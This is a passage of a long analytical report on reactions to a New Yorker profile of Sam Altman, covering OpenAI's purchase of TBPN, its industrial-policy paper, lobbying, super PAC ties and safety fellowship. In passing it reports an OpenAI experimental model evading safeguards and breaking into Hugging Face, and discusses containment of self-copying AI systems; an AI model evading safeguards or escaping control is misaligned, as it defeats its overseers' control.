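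Some critics may also have become Altman's competitors because they distrusted him. Amodei left OpenAI after the quarrels he recorded in his notes. People who decide that their chief executive is dishonest tend to leave, and senior AI researchers who leave one AI company often start or join another. Readers who discounted every competitor would therefore dismiss many sincere critics and be left mostly with people who stayed, many of whom own OpenAI shares. Still, somebody chose which private notes the reporters would see, and readers cannot know what that person held back.

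Other accusations come from people who did not found rival companies. Farrow and Marantz reported that an employee took McCauley aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of board briefings. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said it was "kind of completely ignored". Mowshowitz quotes no answer from Altman to this accusation.

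Criticism from Microsoft is harder to attribute to rivalry, because Microsoft owns more than a quarter of OpenAI and would lose a great deal if investors lost faith in it. In a passage Gruber quotes, a senior Microsoft executive said that Altman had "misrepresented, distorted, renegotiated, reneged on agreements". But the executive also had a reason to criticize Altman, since Microsoft executives were arguing at the time that OpenAI's new deal with Amazon could conflict with Microsoft's exclusive rights. OpenAI says the deal violates no earlier contract, and a Microsoft representative said the company was confident that OpenAI understood its legal obligations.

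### The purchase of TBPN

The last part of Mowshowitz's post is about who will report on OpenAI in future. On 2 April 2026, four days before the article came out, OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) describes TBPN as a three-hour talk show, streamed every weekday, on which two former start-up founders, Jordi Hays and John Coogan, interview technology executives and bang a gong to celebrate funding rounds. It had only about 74,000 YouTube subscribers, but they included many founders and investors. Altman had been friendly with Coogan for more than a decade and invested in his first company, the meal-replacement brand Soylent. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) gives the reported price as in the "low hundreds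 of millions".

The announcement (OpenAI, 2026) includes a message to staff in which Simo promised that TBPN would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. She also wrote that she wanted to use the hosts' marketing talent outside the show, and that TBPN would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and a veteran political operator. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* reports that some OpenAI staff were stunned to read about his part in the technology industry's ruthless lobbying campaigns.

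The contract is stricter than the announcement. According to terms that Mowshowitz reproduces from a post on X, OpenAI may not influence the show's choice of guests or topics, control its planning documents, or substantially change, rename or close it. Mowshowitz agreed that the contract "says the right things", but he considered the show dead as soon as it reported to Lehane. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that Altman did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI and said he would help by making "occasional stupid decisions". Lehane gave a more practical defence, telling Semafor that the show would be more effective the more independent people believed it to be.

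Lehane has a point, since OpenAI would be wasting its money if the audience saw TBPN as advertising. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, described the same risk to Michigan Public. But that risk gives OpenAI a reason to make the show look independent. The hosts could still go easy on their owner in ways viewers wouldn't notice, and the contract can't prevent this because it only restricts what OpenAI does. A reader of the newsletter compared the arrangement to The Simpsons, whose writers tease the Fox network but know which subjects to leave alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* also reported that the show's advertising business would shut down, which leaves the hosts dependent on OpenAI's money.

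Eight months later, in December 2026, Kyle Paoletta wrote in Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* that the analysis by TBPN's hosts stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation. After OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its experimental models had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Hays said on the show that where there is fear, there is also a commercial opportunity. But TBPN was cheerful about the industry long before OpenAI owned it, so such a remark is poor evidence that the purchase changed anything. Its choice of guests would be better evidence. When the sale was announced, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, suggested that the hosts could invite him on to prove their independence from Lehane.

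## OpenAI's "New Deal" policy paper and its reception

On 6 April 2026, the day The New Yorker's article went online, OpenAI published a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First". It contains twenty proposals to prepare society for superintelligence, which OpenAI describes as AI that can outperform the smartest people even when those people use AI. OpenAI uses "industrial policy" to mean a broad programme of taxes, benefits, public investment and safety rules. The term normally has a much narrower meaning, government support for chosen industries, such as subsidies for chip factories.

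Altman had already discussed the proposals with Axios in a half-hour interview. In *Sam's superintelligence New Deal*, Allen and VandeHei (2026) reported his view that superintelligence was so close and so disruptive that America needed a new social contract. He compared the scale of the task to the reforms of the early 1900s and to the New Deal, the public works, labour laws and social insurance that President Franklin Roosevelt introduced during the Great Depression. He thought a world-shaking cyberattack within the year was "totally possible". He was more modest about the proposals, saying "Some will be good. Some will be bad."

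Allen and VandeHei called the paper "as much corporate strategy as policy paper" and noted that Altman has every reason to hype his technology, since hype helps him raise money. They were still impressed that the man building superintelligence had said capitalism as we know it would not be enough. They also disclosed that OpenAI helps fund Axios's local news sites through a licensing and technology agreement.

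The comparison with the New Deal makes OpenAI's proposals sound stronger than they are. Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, pointed out in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* that the original reforms were binding. They gave workers the right to bargain collectively and set minimum wages and maximum hours, and their supporters won them despite fierce resistance from industrialists. Nemitz described OpenAI's proposals as largely market-friendly and voluntary. According to a machine-written summary on progress.org, OpenAI gave no tax rate, fund size or timetable.

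### Proposals for sharing the gains

Eleven of the twenty proposals are about the economy. Allen and VandeHei considered one of them, a Public Wealth Fund, the most radical. The nationally managed fund would buy long-term investments in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The reasoning is that if machines do more of the work, more of the income will go to whoever owns the machines, and people without shares will get none of it.

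OpenAI did not say where the money would come from, only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to start the fund. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes a more specific earlier proposal by Altman to tax companies above a certain size at 2.5 per cent of their market value each year. The companies would pay in shares, which would go into the fund.

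As a rough illustration, a $1 trillion fund that earned 5 per cent a year and paid out all its earnings would distribute $50 billion a year, or about $147 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. To pay everyone $1,000 a year, which would not go far for someone who had lost a job, the fund would need $6.8 trillion. Altman's levy on OpenAI alone, at its $852 billion valuation, would bring in $21.3 billion of shares in the first year, and a 5 per cent return on those shares would be about $3 per person. If the levy covered companies worth $20 trillion, it would take almost fourteen years to collect $6.8 trillion, ignoring changes in share prices and any returns during that time.

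Mowshowitz rejected the fund outright. He thinks a government with huge debts should not build up an investment portfolio when it can tax the gains later. He added that if people lose control of AI, the government will lose the power to tax, and the fund will be useless too. With a fund, however, the public would already own the shares if AI companies later became powerful enough to block a tax. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, worried instead that the fund would tie social programmes to the AI industry's success. Voters who received a yearly payment from AI profits would have a reason to oppose any rule that reduced those profits.

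The tax proposals are meant to protect government revenue if AI replaces workers. The US government depends heavily on taxes on wages, including to fund Social Security, the public pension system, and that revenue would shrink just as more people needed help. OpenAI's suggestions include "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", on corporate income or on lasting profits from AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company also floated a tax on automated labour and incentives for companies that keep and retrain their workers.

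Mowshowitz objected that most of this misses the underlying distortion, which is that governments tax human work heavily and don't tax the machine work that competes with it. A company would still save payroll tax by using a program instead of an employee, however high the tax on its profits. He would rather cut taxes on wages. A tax on automated labour would address his point directly, but automated labour would be hard to define, since ordinary spreadsheets also do work that clerks used to do.

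OpenAI proposed an "efficiency dividend", in which employers would turn some of the productivity gains from AI into better benefits or shorter hours. Governments would encourage companies and unions to try a 32-hour week at full pay for a limited period. For output to stay the same, each hour of work would have to produce 25 per cent more than in a 40-hour week. Nemitz contrasted these optional trials with the 35-hour week in the German car industry, which unions and employers set in binding agreements. Mowshowitz opposes government interference in working hours and thinks a state that wants to redistribute money should do so directly.

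The safety-net proposal has the clearest mechanism. The government would first get existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, working properly at scale. It would then choose measures of job losses caused by AI and set thresholds in advance. When the numbers crossed a threshold, cash payments, unemployment benefits and wage insurance (which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job) would rise automatically. Congress would not have to pass an emergency law while people were losing their jobs. The extra support would end when conditions stabilized.

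Mowshowitz liked this idea best of the economic proposals, but he asked why OpenAI expected the extra help to be temporary if AI would keep improving. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank that largely welcomed the paper, had a similar concern. Its *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compared OpenAI's help for "industry-specific displacement" to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct programme with restrictive eligibility rules. The institute wants Congress to help everyone who loses a job, whether or not they can prove that AI was responsible. That would also avoid the need to determine AI's role in each job loss, which is difficult because employers rarely have a single reason for cutting staff.

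OpenAI's interests are most obvious in its "Right to AI" proposal, which calls on governments to treat access to AI as they treated access to literacy, electricity and the internet, and to make it free or cheap for workers, schools and libraries. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* observed that calling AI an economic necessity also helps win paying subscribers. Mowshowitz summarized the proposal as "Give us all the money." Electricity companies also gained from rural electrification, so the benefit to OpenAI doesn't make the idea wrong, but it is a reason for governments to ask what they would be buying and from whom.

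### Proposals for controlling powerful models

The other nine proposals are about safety and public control. OpenAI wants common standards for auditing AI models and a network of independent auditors. It expects that the few models capable enough to threaten national security will eventually need audits before and after release. Companies would also report failures, misuse and near misses to the authorities, so that other companies could learn from each incident.

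Nemitz suspects that such rules could protect large companies, which could afford to comply, from smaller competitors, which could not. His suspicion is reasonable in general but fits these proposals poorly, because OpenAI would reserve the strictest audits for the most powerful models, which only a few rich companies can build. Even so, Nemitz thinks the arrangement would leave OpenAI in control of the most advanced AI while smaller companies worked below the level that regulators cared about.

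OpenAI also proposed "model containment playbooks", advance plans for limiting the damage from a dangerous AI system that is already loose. In a passage Allen and VandeHei quote, it warned of systems that "cannot be easily recalled" because they act on their own and can copy themselves. Governments and companies would coordinate their response, drawing on experience from cybersecurity and public health. Mowshowitz thought the paper began to discuss the real problem here, but he saw no sign that OpenAI understood how hard containment would be. If such a system were smarter than the people trying to contain it, a plan written beforehand might be of little use.

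The corporate governance proposal is the most relevant to The New Yorker's question about whether anyone can trust Altman. OpenAI recommended that leading AI companies become public benefit corporations, build a mission into their decision-making, and guard against capture by insiders. Salvaggio noted that OpenAI was offering its own much-criticized structure as a model for its rivals. Mowshowitz asked, "How's it working out for you?" The directors who fired Altman in 2023 had a charitable mission and full legal authority but could not make their decision last, which is a bad precedent for the proposal.

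Salvaggio's broader complaint about this half of the paper was that OpenAI was asking governments to do safety work it had once promised to do itself. He also pointed out that OpenAI could let the public help decide how its models behave without waiting for anyone else. But a single company can't set up an industry-wide reporting system or an international network of AI institutes, both of which OpenAI proposed.

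### What reviewers made of it

Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, was the warmest reviewer. He blamed Congress and both parties for leaving the subject to technology companies, and called the paper "more visionary and comprehensive" than anything policymakers had produced. He particularly liked the wealth fund, because the richest tenth of Americans own 93 per cent of all shares. The Searchlight Institute found "a solid foundation of redistributive ideas" and advised lawmakers to hold OpenAI to them. It also welcomed OpenAI's support for modernizing the electricity grid, which the institute already supported. Both reviewers said readers should allow for OpenAI's self-interest, and neither treated the paper as evidence that OpenAI would act on it.

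Several policy specialists quoted in Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) took a similar position. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, agreed with OpenAI that most governments were treating an economic change as a technology problem. But she called the company "the most interested party" and said the conversation should not end with the company that had started it. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had handwritten notes from nine Senate forums on AI policy where people had made the same suggestions. She thought the hard part was building ways to carry them out.

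The harshest critics disagreed about superintelligence. The New Republic's writer found talk of it "pretty silly" and thought OpenAI was using it to make its expansion seem inevitable. The writer also thought OpenAI had designed the paper for Democrats, who might win the autumn elections and then restrict data centers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, believes superintelligence could kill everyone. In remarks Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares welcomed OpenAI's acknowledgement that people might lose control of AI, but said research on wealth funds and four-day weeks did not fulfill its duty to a civilization it was gambling with. He wanted the company to say openly that its AI work was "horribly dangerous" and that it would prefer a much slower global pace.

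Mowshowitz agreed with Soares. He said nothing in the paper followed from the prospect of creating minds more capable than ours, and that a company could have published much the same document about the car or the internet. He was kinder about individual proposals and approved of incident reports, international sharing of information about risks, and limits on how governments use AI. His overall complaint is fair to most of the paper's economic half but too strong for the containment plans, which would make no sense for cars.

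Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested that the paper could do harm even though its ideas were sensible. The proposals would fail unless someone put enormous political effort into them, but OpenAI could still point to them whenever a legislator suggested something more modest. Leicht called this "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He did not think the approach was doomed, and said the industry could prove him wrong by spending its political money on the same agenda.

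Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws. He told Goldman that the paper was "a real improvement" on OpenAI's earlier ones and that its proposals for audits, incident reports and limits on government use were good. On X, however, he agreed with Leicht and said that for now it was correct to see the paper as a "cynical comms document". He invited OpenAI to "take costly actions to prove me wrong".

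Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher, replied that skepticism was "totally reasonable". He said that he had led a group of researchers who suggested many of the proposals and commented on all of them, and that this was his first policy project. He conceded that "at this stage these are just words" and said OpenAI would have to do much more. His reply is good evidence that some of the people behind the paper were sincere. But the critics mainly doubted the people who direct OpenAI's lobbying, and Ecoffet is not one of them.

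### Whether OpenAI timed the release

The New Republic called it convenient that the paper appeared on the same day as The New Yorker's article. Leicht also cited the timing as a reason for pessimism. OpenAI knew an article was coming, because the reporters had interviewed Altman repeatedly.

The paper itself cannot have been a last-minute reaction, because a group of researchers had worked through the proposals, Altman had given Axios an interview, and OpenAI had organized an hour-long online event with him for that afternoon. OpenAI promised "special timing" in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the issue of its policy newsletter that announced the event, but this probably meant only that the issue was outside the usual schedule.

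OpenAI could still have chosen the date late, but there is no public evidence that it knew which day the magazine would publish. The paper and the article both came out on a Monday. The New Yorker dates its issues on Mondays, and a company that wants a week of attention has a reason to choose the same day, so a coincidence is less surprising than it looks. If OpenAI hoped to distract people from the article, it failed. Goldman and Salvaggio both discussed the article alongside the paper, and a central question in Goldman's report was how far to believe OpenAI.

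### OpenAI's record on regulation

Calvin's request for actions that would require OpenAI to give something up is a sensible test, because a company that opposes regulation can easily publish a paper in favour of it. OpenAI's lobbying on bills is more informative, since those bills could impose legal duties on the company.

The worst evidence against OpenAI is its opposition to SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and report incidents, and they could have been liable for catastrophic harm. It also included a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Salvaggio shows that much of this reappears in OpenAI's paper as audits, incident reports and broader access to AI. OpenAI warned that the bill would threaten growth and drive engineers out of the state,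 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after the company lobbied him to do so.

Salvaggio offered the sympathetic explanation that OpenAI may have supported the bill's aims but objected to its details or to a state making the rules. There is a decent case for one national rule over fifty different ones, but Congress had no comparable law ready in 2024, so opposing state action in practice meant choosing to have no such rules for the time being.

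In 2025 California considered SB 53, a milder bill that would make AI companies disclose more about their safety practices. That August OpenAI sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asking him to accept compliance with federal or international safety frameworks as compliance with state law. This request to change how the law would work fits the sympathetic explanation fairly well.

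OpenAI's treatment of the bill's supporters is harder to defend. It sent a sheriff to one nonprofit advocate's home to deliver a subpoena, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. (Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) OpenAI was investigating whether Musk had funded or directed nonprofits that criticized it. Calvin, whose organization was among the targets, told Goldman that OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. A company sued by a billionaire may reasonably ask whether he is paying its opponents. But small nonprofits must spend time and legal fees responding, and the demands arrived during a debate over a law OpenAI wanted to change, so they could have discouraged critics whatever the company intended.

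OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, according to Platformer and Nemitz. Nemitz recalls that Altman publicly threatened to leave Europe if the company could not comply with the law. Nemitz also cites an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that OpenAI and other technology companies had helped weaken the code of practice that accompanies the act.

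On 9 April, three days after OpenAI released its paper, Wired reported that the company had testified in favour of SB 3444, an Illinois bill on AI developers' liability. According to Fortune (2026), a developer would not be liable if its AI caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, even if the AI had helped someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Platformer reports that this protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Carelessness alone would therefore not make a developer liable. Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

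OpenAI initially defended its support for the Illinois bill but retreated within weeks. In PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, spokesperson Jamie Radice says OpenAI supports "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people use the technology. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony to the Illinois Senate in May, in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said, "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help bring state rules into line with national standards, and that the company had said nothing about liability.

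Her explanation may be literally accurate, since neither Radice's statement nor the arguments PPC Land quotes from Niedermeyer's earlier testimony mention liability. But it is a poor excuse, because a company with professional lobbyists would have known that protection from lawsuits was the bill's most striking feature and that legislators would take its support as approval.

### Leading the Future

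The critics' other main piece of evidence was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 with $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group planned to support politicians in both parties who were friendly to the AI industry and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. One of its main targets was Bores, a congressional candidate who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Calvin complained to Goldman that the group was attacking politicians for supporting "the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

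Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, calculated that this was about a third of the $75 million Leading the Future had raised. OpenAI says the money has nothing to do with the company. When Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports more regulation, Lehane told OpenAI's staff that the company would not make similar donations. Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Lehane's reason was that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its own political spending.

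Some OpenAI employees were not satisfied, and in May they pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June, the company said that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that OpenAI neither directed the group nor could see into its operations. It added in bold: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

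The separation was less complete than that statement suggests. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Lehane had advised on creating the super PAC and that people in AI policy circles believed he had picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when Transformer asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated nonprofit Build American AI, listed OpenAI among his four funders in a text message and later said that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI replied that Lehane had been consulted at the start and had no current role. The super PAC said neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders made all the decisions.

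Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman. OpenAI said the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI either, but Leamer had explained that Leading the Future funds the group, so their money could have reached it indirectly. That would reconcile most of the statements about money, though not Leamer's remark about having a say. There is no public evidence that OpenAI itself paid anything. But a legislator who saw OpenAI's president financing attacks on Bores would probably connect them with the company's wishes. Daniel Eth, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, had made the same point in April when he asked readers to put themselves "in the shoes of a politician". Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability told Inc. (2026) that boards should consider how executives' political donations affect a company's reputation.

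Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future ended June with $31.5 million after transferring $20 million to affiliated groups. By then, the super PAC's positions had begun to move closer to OpenAI's. It endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the law's sponsor. Transformer saw a parallel with OpenAI's change of policy, but the shift does not prove that OpenAI was directing the super PAC, since both may have been responding to the same voters.

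### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI had invited comments on its paper and offered research grants. On 9 June, it updated its original announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), to report more than 400 responses. OpenAI's grant application form, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), allowed researchers to "develop, evaluate, or challenge" the proposals.

In August OpenAI chose fourteen projects to share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models. Chalfant (2026) noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the American recipients came from across the political spectrum. Several projects are working on details that the paper left out. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute will connect measures of job disruption to specific policies,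 and the Tax Foundation will compare ways of replacing lost revenue. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. Another project will set out warning signs for AI systems that improve themselves without control, and rules for when companies should alert governments.

The grants are useful but small. The cash comes to about $71,000 per project, and the total is one twenty-fifth of what the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future. None of the projects examines shorter working weeks or how AI companies should govern themselves. Mowshowitz had said he would believe OpenAI when it spent heavily on its proposals and risked antagonizing opponents of regulation such as the Abundance Institute. The institute instead received one of the grants, to study how states can expand their electricity supply.

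OpenAI's position on legislation changed more. When it disowned the liability shield in its May testimony, it also endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315, which became law that summer. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Companies must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Small companies are exempt from the audits, which partly addresses Nemitz's worry about a moat. The audits check compliance with the law, which falls short of the pre-release examination of dangerous models that OpenAI had described in its paper. Still, endorsing the bill was the kind of costly action Calvin had asked for, and he told Politico that he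 was pleasantly surprised.

OpenAI had other reasons to change course. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reported that the industry's campaign for a favorable federal law was struggling, and that Lehane had turned to the states as a backup. Under his plan, which he calls "reverse federalism," similar rules in several large states would become a national standard in practice. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, gave Cities 92.9, an Illinois radio station, much the same reason for supporting SB 315. Employees had also objected to the liability bill. Given these other pressures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the April paper mattered, and there is no evidence that The New Yorker's article caused the change.

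In its August letter *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), OpenAI told Newsom that it supported a California bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. The paper had named child protection as one of the purposes of sensible regulation. In September OpenAI hired more state lobbyists, including former policy staff from Amazon and Meta, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). The hiring does not show whether OpenAI wants stronger or weaker state laws, since a larger team could push for either.

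All of these endorsements concern safety. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that OpenAI has lobbied for a bill to create a public wealth fund, raise taxes on capital or shorten the working week, the proposals that prompted the comparison with the New Deal. The researchers it is paying to study the economic ideas will report in 2027.

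## How Altman and OpenAI replied

Altman first replied before the article came out, when Farrow and Marantz put their findings to him during the reporting and fact-checking. They printed his answers beside the accusations. He denied some stories outright, including that Y Combinator had fired him. He offered milder versions of others, or said he had not known about them, as with Kushner's call to Murati. He often said he did not remember.

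Readers can learn very little from that last answer, because both an honest person and a dishonest one could safely say they didn't remember. Altman may not have known exactly which messages and notes the reporters held, and a document could have contradicted a flat denial but not a failure of memory.

According to people on a tense phone call after Altman's 2023 firing, the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he told them, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he does not recall the remark, but Mowshowitz pointed out that he does not deny it either. If it was a confession, it is among the most damaging lines in the article. But Altman had just lost his job and, if he thought the charge unfair, might have said it in exasperation. The people who remember the remark were also probably parties to the dispute.

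Altman's reply to the reporters about China is weaker, because it disputed only the wording of his claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" without addressing whether the claim was true. When US intelligence officials asked him to support it, he reportedly said, "I've heard things." After a later meeting, he told an official he would follow up with evidence, but according to Farrow and Marantz he never did.

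Farrow and Marantz also asked Altman whether running an AI company came with "an elevated requirement of integrity". They wrote that until recently his answer to such questions had been a clear yes. This time he added that "a lot of businesses" could have a huge impact on society, good and bad. He later sent a second statement agreeing that the job demands "a heightened level of integrity" and saying he felt that responsibility daily.

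Altman's two answers don't strictly conflict, since someone can believe that AI companies need unusual integrity and that banks and drug companies do too. The first was unprepared and probably better reflects how he had come to see OpenAI, as one important business among many, but the second is the one people can hold him to. Most of the people the reporters interviewed thought he was now asking for a lower standard than he had originally proposed for himself.

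### The Safety Fellowship

OpenAI also answered particular points while the reporters were checking them. It produced the minutes of Karnofsky's vote, for example, and called the account of the "countries plan" ridiculous. After publication, however, The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reported that the company had not publicly responded to the New Yorker article's specific claims.

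At 12:12 pm on 6 April, hours after the article went online, OpenAI announced on social media that it would pay outside researchers to study the safety and alignment of advanced AI. The pilot programme would run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI would give fellows a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors, and would expect each of them to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. The topics included the most harmful kinds of misuse and "agentic oversight", which means supervising AI systems that act on their own.

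Farrow pointed out the timing on social media and contrasted the fellowship with what he and Marantz had reported about OpenAI's own safety work. OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. An OpenAI representative had also told the reporters that existential safety was "not, like, a thing".

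The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI was reacting to the article. It had already set the dates, found office space in Berkeley and opened an application form, which it is very unlikely to have done in one morning. It could still have chosen when to post the announcement, as it could with the policy paper released the same day.

Farrow's point about the teams is stronger. OpenAI closed the superalignment team in May 2024 after its two leaders left, and one of them, Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October, it closed the AGI-readiness team, which worked on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. OpenAI disbanded a third group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after sixteen months. Three closures in under two years make it hard for any group to finish a long project or gain enough standing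 to delay a product, though companies reorganise often and, as roon said in the alignment team's defence, OpenAI still has people doing the kind of work these teams did.

In February, before the article appeared, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its annual return to the US tax authority. The new text commits OpenAI to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", as the company had long described its mission elsewhere. The deletion might reflect a change of priorities, or lawyers might have been making the two descriptions match. The tax return doesn't show how many researchers work on safety or how much computing power they get.

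The representative's remark has a similar weakness. Mowshowitz had some sympathy for him because "existential safety" is not a standard term, but thought anyone at OpenAI should know what it meant. Altman's own answers matter more, since he decides what the company pays for. He told the reporters that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff". When they asked for specifics, he said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Tech Brew also singled out this reply as vague.

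The fellowship could not replace the teams that OpenAI had closed. Fellows would get credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, so they would presumably study the models much as paying customers can. An internal team, by contrast, can examine a model before release and argue for a delay. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, noted that OpenAI had not explained how the fellows' findings would affect product decisions. However, OpenAI never described the fellowship as a replacement, and outsiders may find it easier to publish results that embarrass the company.

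### The firebomb and Altman's blog post

Four days after the article appeared, between about 3:30 and 4 a.m. on Friday 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire on top of the driveway gate. Security staff put it out, according to The Decoder, and nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, a man appeared at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security guards told investigators he said he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, and recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document about AI.

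That afternoon Altman published a post on his personal blog. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reproduces much of it. He began with a photograph of his husband and their small child, which he hoped might dissuade the next person from attacking the house. Then, without naming The New Yorker, he wrote, "There was an incendiary article about me a few days ago." Someone had told him the day before the attack that the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and "made things more dangerous for me". He had brushed this aside, but now, awake in the middle of the night and angry, he thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

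He also said he was not proud of being conflict-averse, which had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI", or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board". He called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation" and apologised to people he had hurt.

Altman's apology does not address the directors' 2023 complaint that he was not candid with them. He apologised for how he behaved in the quarrel that followed, or perhaps in the quarrel as a whole, and someone can handle a conflict badly without deceiving anybody. "Conflict-averse" is also a mild description. It might explain why a chief executive would offer two people the same job, to avoid disappointing either of them, but it is a poor explanation for telling the Amodeis that a colleague had accused them of plotting a coup, if he did so, because that was likely to start a fight.

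Altman was proud of having refused Musk the "unilateral control he wanted over OpenAI", a point he would soon have to defend under oath in Musk's lawsuit. He also defended the company's purpose, arguing that AI would expand what people can do more than any earlier tool and that the world deserved "huge amounts" of it. He compared the industry's power struggles to the Ring of Power, which corrupts the people who want it in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels. He said that control of AI should not become too concentrated and that it was important that "the democratic process remains more powerful than companies".

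Altman replied that no one person or company should control everyone's future. This partly answers the question in the magazine's headline, which was whether a man who might have that control could be trusted. But he did not explain who could stop him at OpenAI, where the directors had tried in 2023 and failed. In the passages that TheWrap and other outlets quoted, he also did not mention the computing power promised to the superalignment team, the merger clause in the Microsoft deal, the record of Karnofsky's vote or the safety review in India. He could hardly be expected to rebut the article line by line just after his home was attacked, but he wrote that it was as good a time as any "to address a few things", and these were the accusations that documents could help to settle.

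### Whether the article led to the attack

Altman said a friend or colleague had warned him that the article had raised the risk to him, and that he should have taken the warning more seriously. He did not claim that the man who threw the firebomb had read The New Yorker, but many readers took him to mean more than he said. Robert Wright's NonZero Newsletter described the post as suggesting a causal link between the two kinds of attack, and in May SFist (2026) was still reporting that Altman had suggested the article may have played a role in Moreno-Gama's actions.

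Court papers point to a different motive. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) summarises the federal criminal complaint, which describes the document police found on Moreno-Gama. Its author discussed the danger AI poses to humanity and "our impending extinction", and wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example". According to prosecutors, the document also contained names and addresses of directors, chief executives and investors at other AI companies. Someone provoked by a profile of Altman would have had little reason to compile such a list. None of the published extracts mentions the article or the accusation that Altman is dishonest.

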